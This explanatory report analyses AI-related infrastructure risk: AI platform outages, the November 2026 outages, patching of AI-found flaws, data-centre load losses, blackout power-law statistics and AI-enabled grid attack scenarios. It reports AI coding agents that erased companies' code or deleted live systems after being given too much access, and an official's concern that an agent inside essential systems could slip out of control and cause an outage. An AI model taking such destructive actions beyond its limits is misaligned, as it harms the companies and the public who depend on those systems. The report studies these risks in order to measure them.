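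Outages of hosted AI models are also becoming more common. Using data from the outage tracker Downdetector, IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports 6 days of high disruption for AI platforms in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Downdetector counts users' complaints, and AI had many more users by 2026, so the platforms' reliability may have fallen less than these figures suggest. Utilities that depend on a hosted model still have to add its outages to their own failure rate.

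*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Brian Jackson (2026), explains why precautions may not be enough. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly linked that operators have little time to respond. Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" because companies are adding fast-acting AI agents to systems that already fit this description. A utility can use Perrow's theory to identify systems where accidents are likely, but it needs a failure record to estimate how often they happen.

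### Outages blamed on AI coding tools

AI can also cause outages by writing or changing the software that infrastructure runs on. Jackson cites reports of AI agents that erased companies' code. The most prominent dispute concerns Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to much of the economy. According to the newsletter Nextool AI, the Financial Times tied two AWS outages to AI coding tools, and AWS disputed the link. Marcus's *Remember how I warned you a year ago that maintaining GenAI code* notes that the newspaper later reported that Amazon had held an engineering meeting after AI-related outages. Marcus had warned a year earlier that maintaining AI-generated code would be harder than writing it.

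Both accounts could be partly right. If an AI agent deletes a live system because an engineer gave it too much access, the outage counts towards AI's etiologic fraction. Whether it also counts towards the excess fraction depends on how often engineers with the same access cause such outages themselves. Amazon could settle that question by publishing its outages per 10,000 software changes, separately for changes made with and without AI.

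### The outages of November 2026

On 17 November, after a week of failures at airlines, banks and software companies, the AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) claimed in *Wake up! America's infrastructure is melting* that AI appeared to be partly responsible. He suggested three possible causes: inexperienced people using AI to write vulnerable code, AI agents causing harm through unrestricted internet access, and criminals or governments using AI for attacks. He conceded that nobody knew how much was due to malice and how much to incompetence, and that a failure at the railway company Amtrak, which he had first included, was a separate issue.

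*Incidents in the news*, a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine failures from that week. The table combines that list with later official accounts.

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Hidden Windows defect, exposed by maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand |
| 13 November | FAA | New router flooded the network |
| 13 November | Workday | Backup site wrote to live databases |
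| 13 November | Anthropic | None found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | None found |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug; an FBI official pointed to a software release that day |
| 17 November | NSA | Patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| 17 November | Apple | Internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None found |

The reported causes match none of Marcus's three suggestions. Administration officials told Congress that there was no evidence of attacks. Microsoft denied that AI agents were involved, and its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to the defect combined with three normally harmless conditions. That explanation doesn't rule out the first suggestion, because it would hold whether a person or an AI had written the faulty code. Marcus told Lichtenberg that he doubted the companies were being fully candid.

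The FAA case shows that the mere use of AI can mislead people about the cause of a failure. In *What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), Marcus noted that the agency had announced the national rollout of an AI flight-routing tool three days before the ground stop. But the official explanation hardly changed as investigators learned more, and none of the accounts below gives the tool a role. Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*, reported a day later that a contractor had been updating old equipment. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy later told senators that a router error and poor network monitoring had contributed, according to Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop*. Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) reports that in December the head of the FAA described a misconfigured router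 on a flawed fibre line.

The evidence is better for a fourth route, which Marcus did not list. AI tools are finding software flaws much faster than before. Companies are rushing to patch them, and some patches break the systems they are meant to protect. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) quotes leading members of the congressional intelligence committees who hold this view. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that Wall Street executives and NSA officials had told Congress the same. However, Surfing Complexity notes that the NSA failure is the only one of the nine that reports explicitly link to patching.

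If that is the only case, AI contributed to one of the nine failures. If it also contributed to the three unexplained failures, the total is four of nine, and it could be higher if AI wrote any of the faulty software in the others. Nine incidents with this much missing information don't support a narrower range.

Each software patch carries some risk of an outage, so more patches mean more risk. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Suppose one patch in 10,000 causes a serious outage at a given bank. At 60 patches a month, the bank would have such an outage about once in 14 years. At 1,200 a month, it would have one about every eight months, even though each patch is no riskier. Microsoft bundles many fixes into one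 update, which lowers the rate of outages, but companies under pressure also skip tests, which raises it.

The same article offers a way to reduce the exposure. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,000 publicly disclosed flaws in 2026, and attackers are known to have exploited 1,363 of them, or 1.4%. Companies that patched those first could test the other patches properly. But some of the other 98.6% may be unexploited only because companies patched them quickly. Representative Jim Himes told reporters that the fast pace of patching was vital even if it caused more outages. An estimate of AI's net effect would have to subtract the attacks that the patches prevented, which nobody can observe.

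It is also uncertain whether the week was unusual, because Surfing Complexity collected incidents that made the news and there is no matching count for ordinary weeks. If two such failures make the news in an average week, a week with nine or more would happen by chance about once in 80 years. If the average is five, it would happen three or four times a year. After the first two failures, reporters were probably also more willing to cover minor ones, such as Marriott's sign-in problems.

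In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, published on 1 December, Hanna and Muldowney treat AI less as a tool than as a reason to cut staff. They blame failures on technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts in old software that companies postpone fixing. In their view, companies that cut staff and push for faster output lose the people who understand the old systems, which then break even if no one has used AI to change the code. They don't expect private companies to publish the true causes. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because technical debt existed long before AI. If it is right, failures should be more common at companies that recently cut their engineering staff than at similar companies that did not.

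### When nobody can take over by hand

Losing experienced staff could have worse consequences at a water or power utility than at a bank. In *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper published in December, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace workers gradually and leave "fewer opportunities for humans to intervene in real time or reverse course". They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet and acquired security problems they still have. They advise building in protections now, before changing course becomes too expensive.

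Losing the ability to operate by hand would affect how long failures last more than how often they happen. Suppose a pumping station stops four times a year and its operators restart it by hand in an hour each time, so the town loses four hours of pumping a year. An AI controller then halves the number of stops, and the utility no longer keeps trained operators on site. If each restart now takes five hours, the town loses ten hours a year, even though the station stops less often.

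The harm was small at Aliquippa in 2023, and at some of the utilities attacked in July 2026, because staff could run the equipment manually. An analyst who uses those events as a baseline for a utility without such staff will underestimate the harm. Gartner recommends an override mode that only authorised operators can use, but an override helps little if nobody on duty knows how to run the plant manually. Utilities could cheaply test this skill by timing a manual restart once or twice a year and recording the result.

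The risk is probably still small on most power grids, since few operators in the IEA survey used AI in daily operations. It would grow with adoption, and Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the grid. They also note that AI in turn depends on infrastructure, since it needs data centres, which need power and water. A grid operator whose forecasting model runs in a data centre could lose the model in the same blackout it was supposed to help prevent.

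### Data centres as a load

Data centres can strain the grid by drawing too much power or by suddenly drawing much less. CSIS forecasts that their demand in the United States will rise from 4 to 84 gigawatts by 2030. Whether that causes shortages depends on what else changes. Conventional power plants were already unavailable more often than usual in 2025, so a shortage on a hot evening might happen only because of both plant outages and new data centres. Data centres could also prevent some shortages by using less power when the grid is under stress. CSIS cites an estimate that up to 100 gigawatts of them could connect with little new generation if they did so.

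A sudden drop in data-centre load is a newer kind of failure. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia made the voltage dip six times within about a minute and a half. NERC found that roughly 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load then left the grid almost at once. The data centres' protective equipment had counted the dips and switched to backup power, and staff had to reconnect the load by hand. The loss of demand raised frequency and voltage, and grid operators had to bring the voltage back down. Rising voltage also drove the cascade in Spain and Portugal nine months later, although data centres did not cause that blackout.

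This was a common-mode failure, because many sites with similar protective settings reacted to the same dips in the same way. The settings were ordinary engineering choices, and data centres also serve email, video and banking, so AI's share of the 1,500 megawatts is only the load that would not have been there without it.

Ordinary outage statistics miss events like the Virginia loss, because the data centres kept running on backup power and added nothing to SAIDI. The record is also too short, and the exposure is changing too fast, for a simple yearly rate to be useful. If data centres drew 84 gigawatts, a disturbance that disconnected 5% of them would remove 4,200 megawatts, almost three times the Virginia loss. Counting only drops of at least 1,000 megawatts also makes the trend harder to read. In an area with 3,000 megawatts of data centres, a third of that load must disconnect to reach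 the threshold, but in an area with 6,000, a sixth is enough. The number of large drops could therefore rise faster than the load, even if each data centre became no more likely to disconnect.

As with near misses, grid operators can learn faster by also counting smaller drops in load. If drops of 1,000 megawatts happen once every two years and drops of 100 megawatts happen five times a year, operators would need about 23 years to detect a doubling in the frequency of the large drops and a little over two years to detect one in the small drops.

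## Very large failures with little or no precedent

Analysts can use counts of small failures to estimate how often large ones happen only if they know how quickly frequency falls as size grows. For blackouts it falls slowly, so a few very large events account for much of the harm, a pattern statisticians call a heavy tail. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) covers 111 blackouts of at least 100 megawatts on the western grid of North America over 22 years. The average size was about 1,500 megawatts and the largest was 30,390, so one blackout accounted for nearly a fifth of all the power lost.

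The whole western grid carries about 150,000 megawatts. If it had failed once in those 22 years, that blackout would have cut off almost as much power as the other 111 combined, but the average would have risen only from 5.05 blackouts a year to 5.09.

The average size is a poor guide too. By resampling the record, Carreras and colleagues estimated that a one-year average falls within 500 megawatts of the true average only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average only slightly more than half the time. If a regulator compared the five years before grid operators adopted an AI tool with the five years after, each five-year average would have a standard deviation of about 900 megawatts, so any difference would mostly reflect chance. Carreras and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of sizes instead of the average, and saying which events have been left out.

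### The power law and the doubts about it

The usual model for blackout sizes is a power law, which gives the share of events that are at least as large as x:

P(size ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−k)

Here x_min is the size above which the law holds, and k describes how quickly events become rarer as size increases. If k is 1, events ten times as large are ten times as rare, so blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 megawatts do as much total harm as those of 100 to 1,000. If one event in ten exceeded 1,000 megawatts, one in 100 would exceed 10,000 under a power law with k = 1, but only one in 10 billion would under an exponential distribution.

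Carreras, Newman and colleagues (2004) presented the original evidence in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series*, which analysed 427 North American blackouts from 1984 to 1998. The tail of the size distribution looked like a power law, and it kept its shape when they removed the 212 blackouts linked to weather. The 2016 study put k for the power lost at 0.98 in the west and 0.82 in the east, although the eastern data fitted poorly. It also estimated that western blackouts above 1,000 megawatts carry nearly three times the risk of those between 100 and 1,000 megawatts if cost rises in proportion to size, and about twelve times the risk if cost rises faster, which the researchers think is likely.

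Carreras and colleagues argue that growing demand uses up the grid's spare capacity until a blackout prompts upgrades, which keeps the grid close to the point where a failure can spread. Weron and Simonsen (2006), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, questioned this theory because the times between blackouts didn't fit it. Carreras and colleagues replied that they do fit if the rate of blackouts changes slowly over time. The dispute matters for AI risk because, if the grid itself determines how far a failure spreads, 10% more triggers of any kind, including attacks, would cause about 10% more blackouts of every size. That may not hold for attackers, who, unlike storms, can choose the worst moment and keep interfering.

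Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tested the model more strictly on 211 American blackouts from 1984 to 2002. Only about 59 were in the tail, each affecting more than 230,000 customers, and these gave a k of 1.3 with a standard error of 0.3. (The paper reports 2.3 because it uses the exponent of the density, which is one higher.) The power law passed the test, but the data couldn't rule out a log-normal distribution, whose tail eventually thins faster. The paper warns that curves which look the same within the data can give enormously different estimates far beyond it.

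The table extrapolates to a blackout of any duration that affects 40 million customers, or about 100 million people at 2.5 people per customer.

| Curve | Blackout of 40 million customers |
|---|---|
| Power law, k = 1.0 | Once in 56 years |
| Power law, k = 1.3 | Once in 260 years |
| Power law, k = 1.6 | Once in 1,240 years |
| Log-normal with the same mean and spread as the data | Once in 13,000 years |

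The log-normal curve predicts 56 blackouts above 230,000 customers, close to the actual 59, so the record gives little reason to reject it. The north-eastern blackout of August 2003, the year after the data end, is a small piece of evidence for the power law. It cut off an estimated 10.7 million customers in one region of the grid alone, more than any blackout in the data. A blackout at least that large should happen about once in 47 years under the power law with k = 1.3, and about once in 260 years under the log-normal curve. The whole blackout covered more than that region, so its full size counts further against the log-normal curve. Duration is also uncertain, because *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) finds that the length of outages can have a power-law tail too.

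### A $100 billion attack on the grid

GovAI estimates that hackers using AI would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage through the American grid. It describes this as four orders of magnitude more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

That claim holds if disruption is measured in person-hours without power. A week-long outage affecting 100 million people is 16.8 billion person-hours. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine cut power to at most 225,000 customers for about three hours, or about 1.7 million person-hours at 2.5 people per customer. The first figure is about 10,000 times the second. Assuming two or three people per customer would change the ratio only to about 12,400 or 8,300.

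Accidental blackouts have come much closer to GovAI's scenario. Mainland Spain and Portugal have about 56 million people, and if all of them had waited for full restoration in April 2025, they would have lost about 0.86 billion person-hours of power. GovAI's scenario is 20 times that, or about 22 years of all the outages that Americans have outside major events. If it happened once in 200 years, it would add an average of about 14 minutes a year to the average customer's 126 minutes, but it would not appear in SAIDI in the other 199 years.

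GovAI considers two routes to such a blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could set off a cascading blackout and then keep the grid from recovering. Keeping the grid down is probably harder than starting the cascade. Spain restored power in 16 hours, so attackers would have to keep disrupting the restart for days while operators looked for them. GovAI finds no single technical step that blocks both routes. The main constraint is the capacity to coordinate many different skills across attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

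A barrier of that kind could hold for decades and then give way quickly. Suppose attackers must disable 50 of 100 targets, and each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 40% chance, they reach 50 about 3% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 60%, they reach 50 about 98% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent. Staff who notice one intrusion can warn other utilities, which makes the barrier stronger, but a flaw in a component that all 100 targets share would make it much weaker.

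GovAI nevertheless concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions designed around it. An AI that let unskilled attackers do that much damage would probably pose more serious risks in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to mount such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to restrain them outside active conflict, so GovAI is unsure what effect better tools would have.

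It suggests that $10 billion in damage may be a more useful threshold, because attacks of that size look qualitatively easier to carry out. At the same cost per person-hour, such an attack would cause 1.7 billion person-hours without power, such as 10 million people losing power for a week. That is still 1,000 times the Ukrainian blackout, but only about twice the upper estimate for the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

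Other scenarios also assume that states hold back, but they differ widely on how large an attack a state would risk. In the large-utility scenario of Murray and colleagues, the attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in direct losses without making retaliation certain, and about a million customers lose power. In a scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's, the attackers also want to avoid all-out war with the United States, yet they black out 93 million people. Deterrence may well limit the size of attacks, but these scenarios don't establish where the limit is.

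Deterrence also doesn't prevent accidents. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, raised the possibility in Axios' *The Big One* that a state already inside essential systems could lose control of an AI agent and cause an outage it didn't intend.

### Lloyd's and the once-in-200-years label

In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge imagine hackers who hide malware in the control rooms of power plants in the north-eastern United States and use it on a July day to damage 50 generators. Fifteen states and Washington DC lose power. About half of the area has it back within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. The cost is $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version of the scenario.

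The standard version is smaller than GovAI's scenario but costs more. *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (Lloyd's, 2015) gives the equivalent of 3.78 days without power for the whole region, or 8.4 billion person-hours, half of GovAI's figure. Its $243 billion cost includes five years of lost economic output. The direct loss of business sales is $60.9 billion, or about $7 per person-hour, close to GovAI's $6. By the five-year measure, 93 million people without power for a day and a half would cost $100 billion, so a dollar threshold means little unless a developer also states which losses count.

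Lloyd's calls the blackout scenario improbable but places it within a "benchmark return period" of 1 in 200 years. The benchmark comes from Solvency II, the European Union's insurance rules, and sets how bad a year insurers must be able to survive. Fortune (2015) reported it as an estimate of how likely the blackout was. Lloyd's encouraged that reading by announcing that the scenario belonged to a class of events thought to be "well within" the benchmark. Taken literally, that means more often than once in 200 years, but Lloyd's did not say how much more often or what else was in the class. The record since 2015 can't settle the frequency, because an event that happens once in 200 years on average has about a 95% chance of not happening in 11 years.

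Lloyd's acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet caused losses on a catastrophic scale, so a rate could not be calculated from past events. The appendix instead extrapolates from 1,102 American outages of all kinds between 2002 and 2014. It estimates that 45 terawatt-hours of electricity would go unsupplied in a 1-in-50-year event, 89 in a 1-in-100-year event and 178 in a 1-in-200-year event. Size doubles each time the frequency halves, which is a power law with k = 1. The three versions of the scenario lose between 18.5 and 67.7 terawatt-hours, which on this curve would happen about once every 20 to 75 years. The appendix does not indicate whether the scenario's 1-in-200 label came from the curve.

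This dataset would be a bad source for the label, because some of its entries are impossible. One records that a thunderstorm on 24 July 2012 cut off 330,000 megawatts and 153 million customers in a single region. Peak demand in that region and its neighbour together was about 190,000 megawatts, and the whole country has fewer than 153 million customers. Someone may have entered kilowatts as megawatts. Another entry gives a thunderstorm loss of 16 terawatt-hours, while the largest plausible entry, from Hurricane Ike in 2008, is 3.7. The extrapolated 1-in-200-year loss of 178 terawatt-hours is also more than all the generators in the two regions could produce in 30 days at full output.

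Better data would improve the curve, but the curve would still mostly describe storms and faults. Using it for cyberattacks assumes that attacks cause large and small blackouts in the same proportion as the weather does.

### Whether the clean record still counts

People who give the lack of precedent a lot of weight think it reflects real barriers. No cyberattack had cut supply in North America in about 26 years to December 2025, although hostile states had the motive and some had access. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considers a successful attack extremely difficult because it would take months of preparation, heavy spending and specialists in many fields. Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because it makes no sense to use up the best tools on everything at once.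 On this view, AI may make some steps cheaper, but attackers would still have to coordinate and would still fear retaliation.

The opposing view is that a new capability changes the process that produced the record. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that skilled labour was the main limit on the number of attacks and that AI is removing that limit. Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, told Axios that part of the danger is that nobody can control who has access to the tools. If they are right, the 26 clean years come from a world with few capable attackers and are a poor guide to one with many.

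Causes other than AI may also produce failures without precedent. The International Monetary Fund reported in 2024 that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017, and much of that period came before language models could have helped attackers. Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, told McDonnell (2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*) that expanding the grid to meet AI's demand for electricity gives adversaries more to attack.

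An analyst doesn't have to choose one view outright. Let q be the probability that the process has changed, which statisticians call the probability of a change-point. The yearly chance of a very large attack is then

chance = (1 − q) × old rate + q × new rate

For the old rate, the Jeffreys prior and 26 years without an event give a mean of 0.019 cyberattacks a year that cut supply. If each such attack is at least as large as the Ukrainian one, and sizes follow a power law with k = 1, then a $10 billion attack, which is 1,000 times as large, would happen 1,000 times less often, or about 0.00002 times a year. No record exists for calculating the new rate, so suppose it is 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years.

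| Probability that the process has changed | $10 billion attack |
|---|---|
| 0% | Once in 50,000 years |
| 1% | Once in about 8,300 years |
| 10% | Once in about 980 years |
| 50% | Once in about 200 years |

With q at 10%, about 98% of the yearly chance comes from the new rate, so a more precise estimate of the old rate would change almost nothing. The two sides disagree about q and the new rate, which are both matters of judgement.

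Small attacks can provide evidence about q, the probability that AI has let in many new attackers, long before a large attack happens. Suppose these new attackers would cause about one small blackout a year in North America, compared with 0.02 a year before. Two years without such a blackout would have a 13.5% chance if AI has let them in and a 96% chance if it hasn't. That would lower q from 10% to about 1.5%, and the estimated frequency of a $10 billion attack would fall from once in 980 years to once in about 5,700.

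If the danger is instead a state that prepares quietly and attacks only during a war, there would be no small blackouts whether or not the danger is real. Two years without one would leave q at almost 10%, and an analyst would learn more from tracking how many utilities have found such a state's intruders inside their networks.
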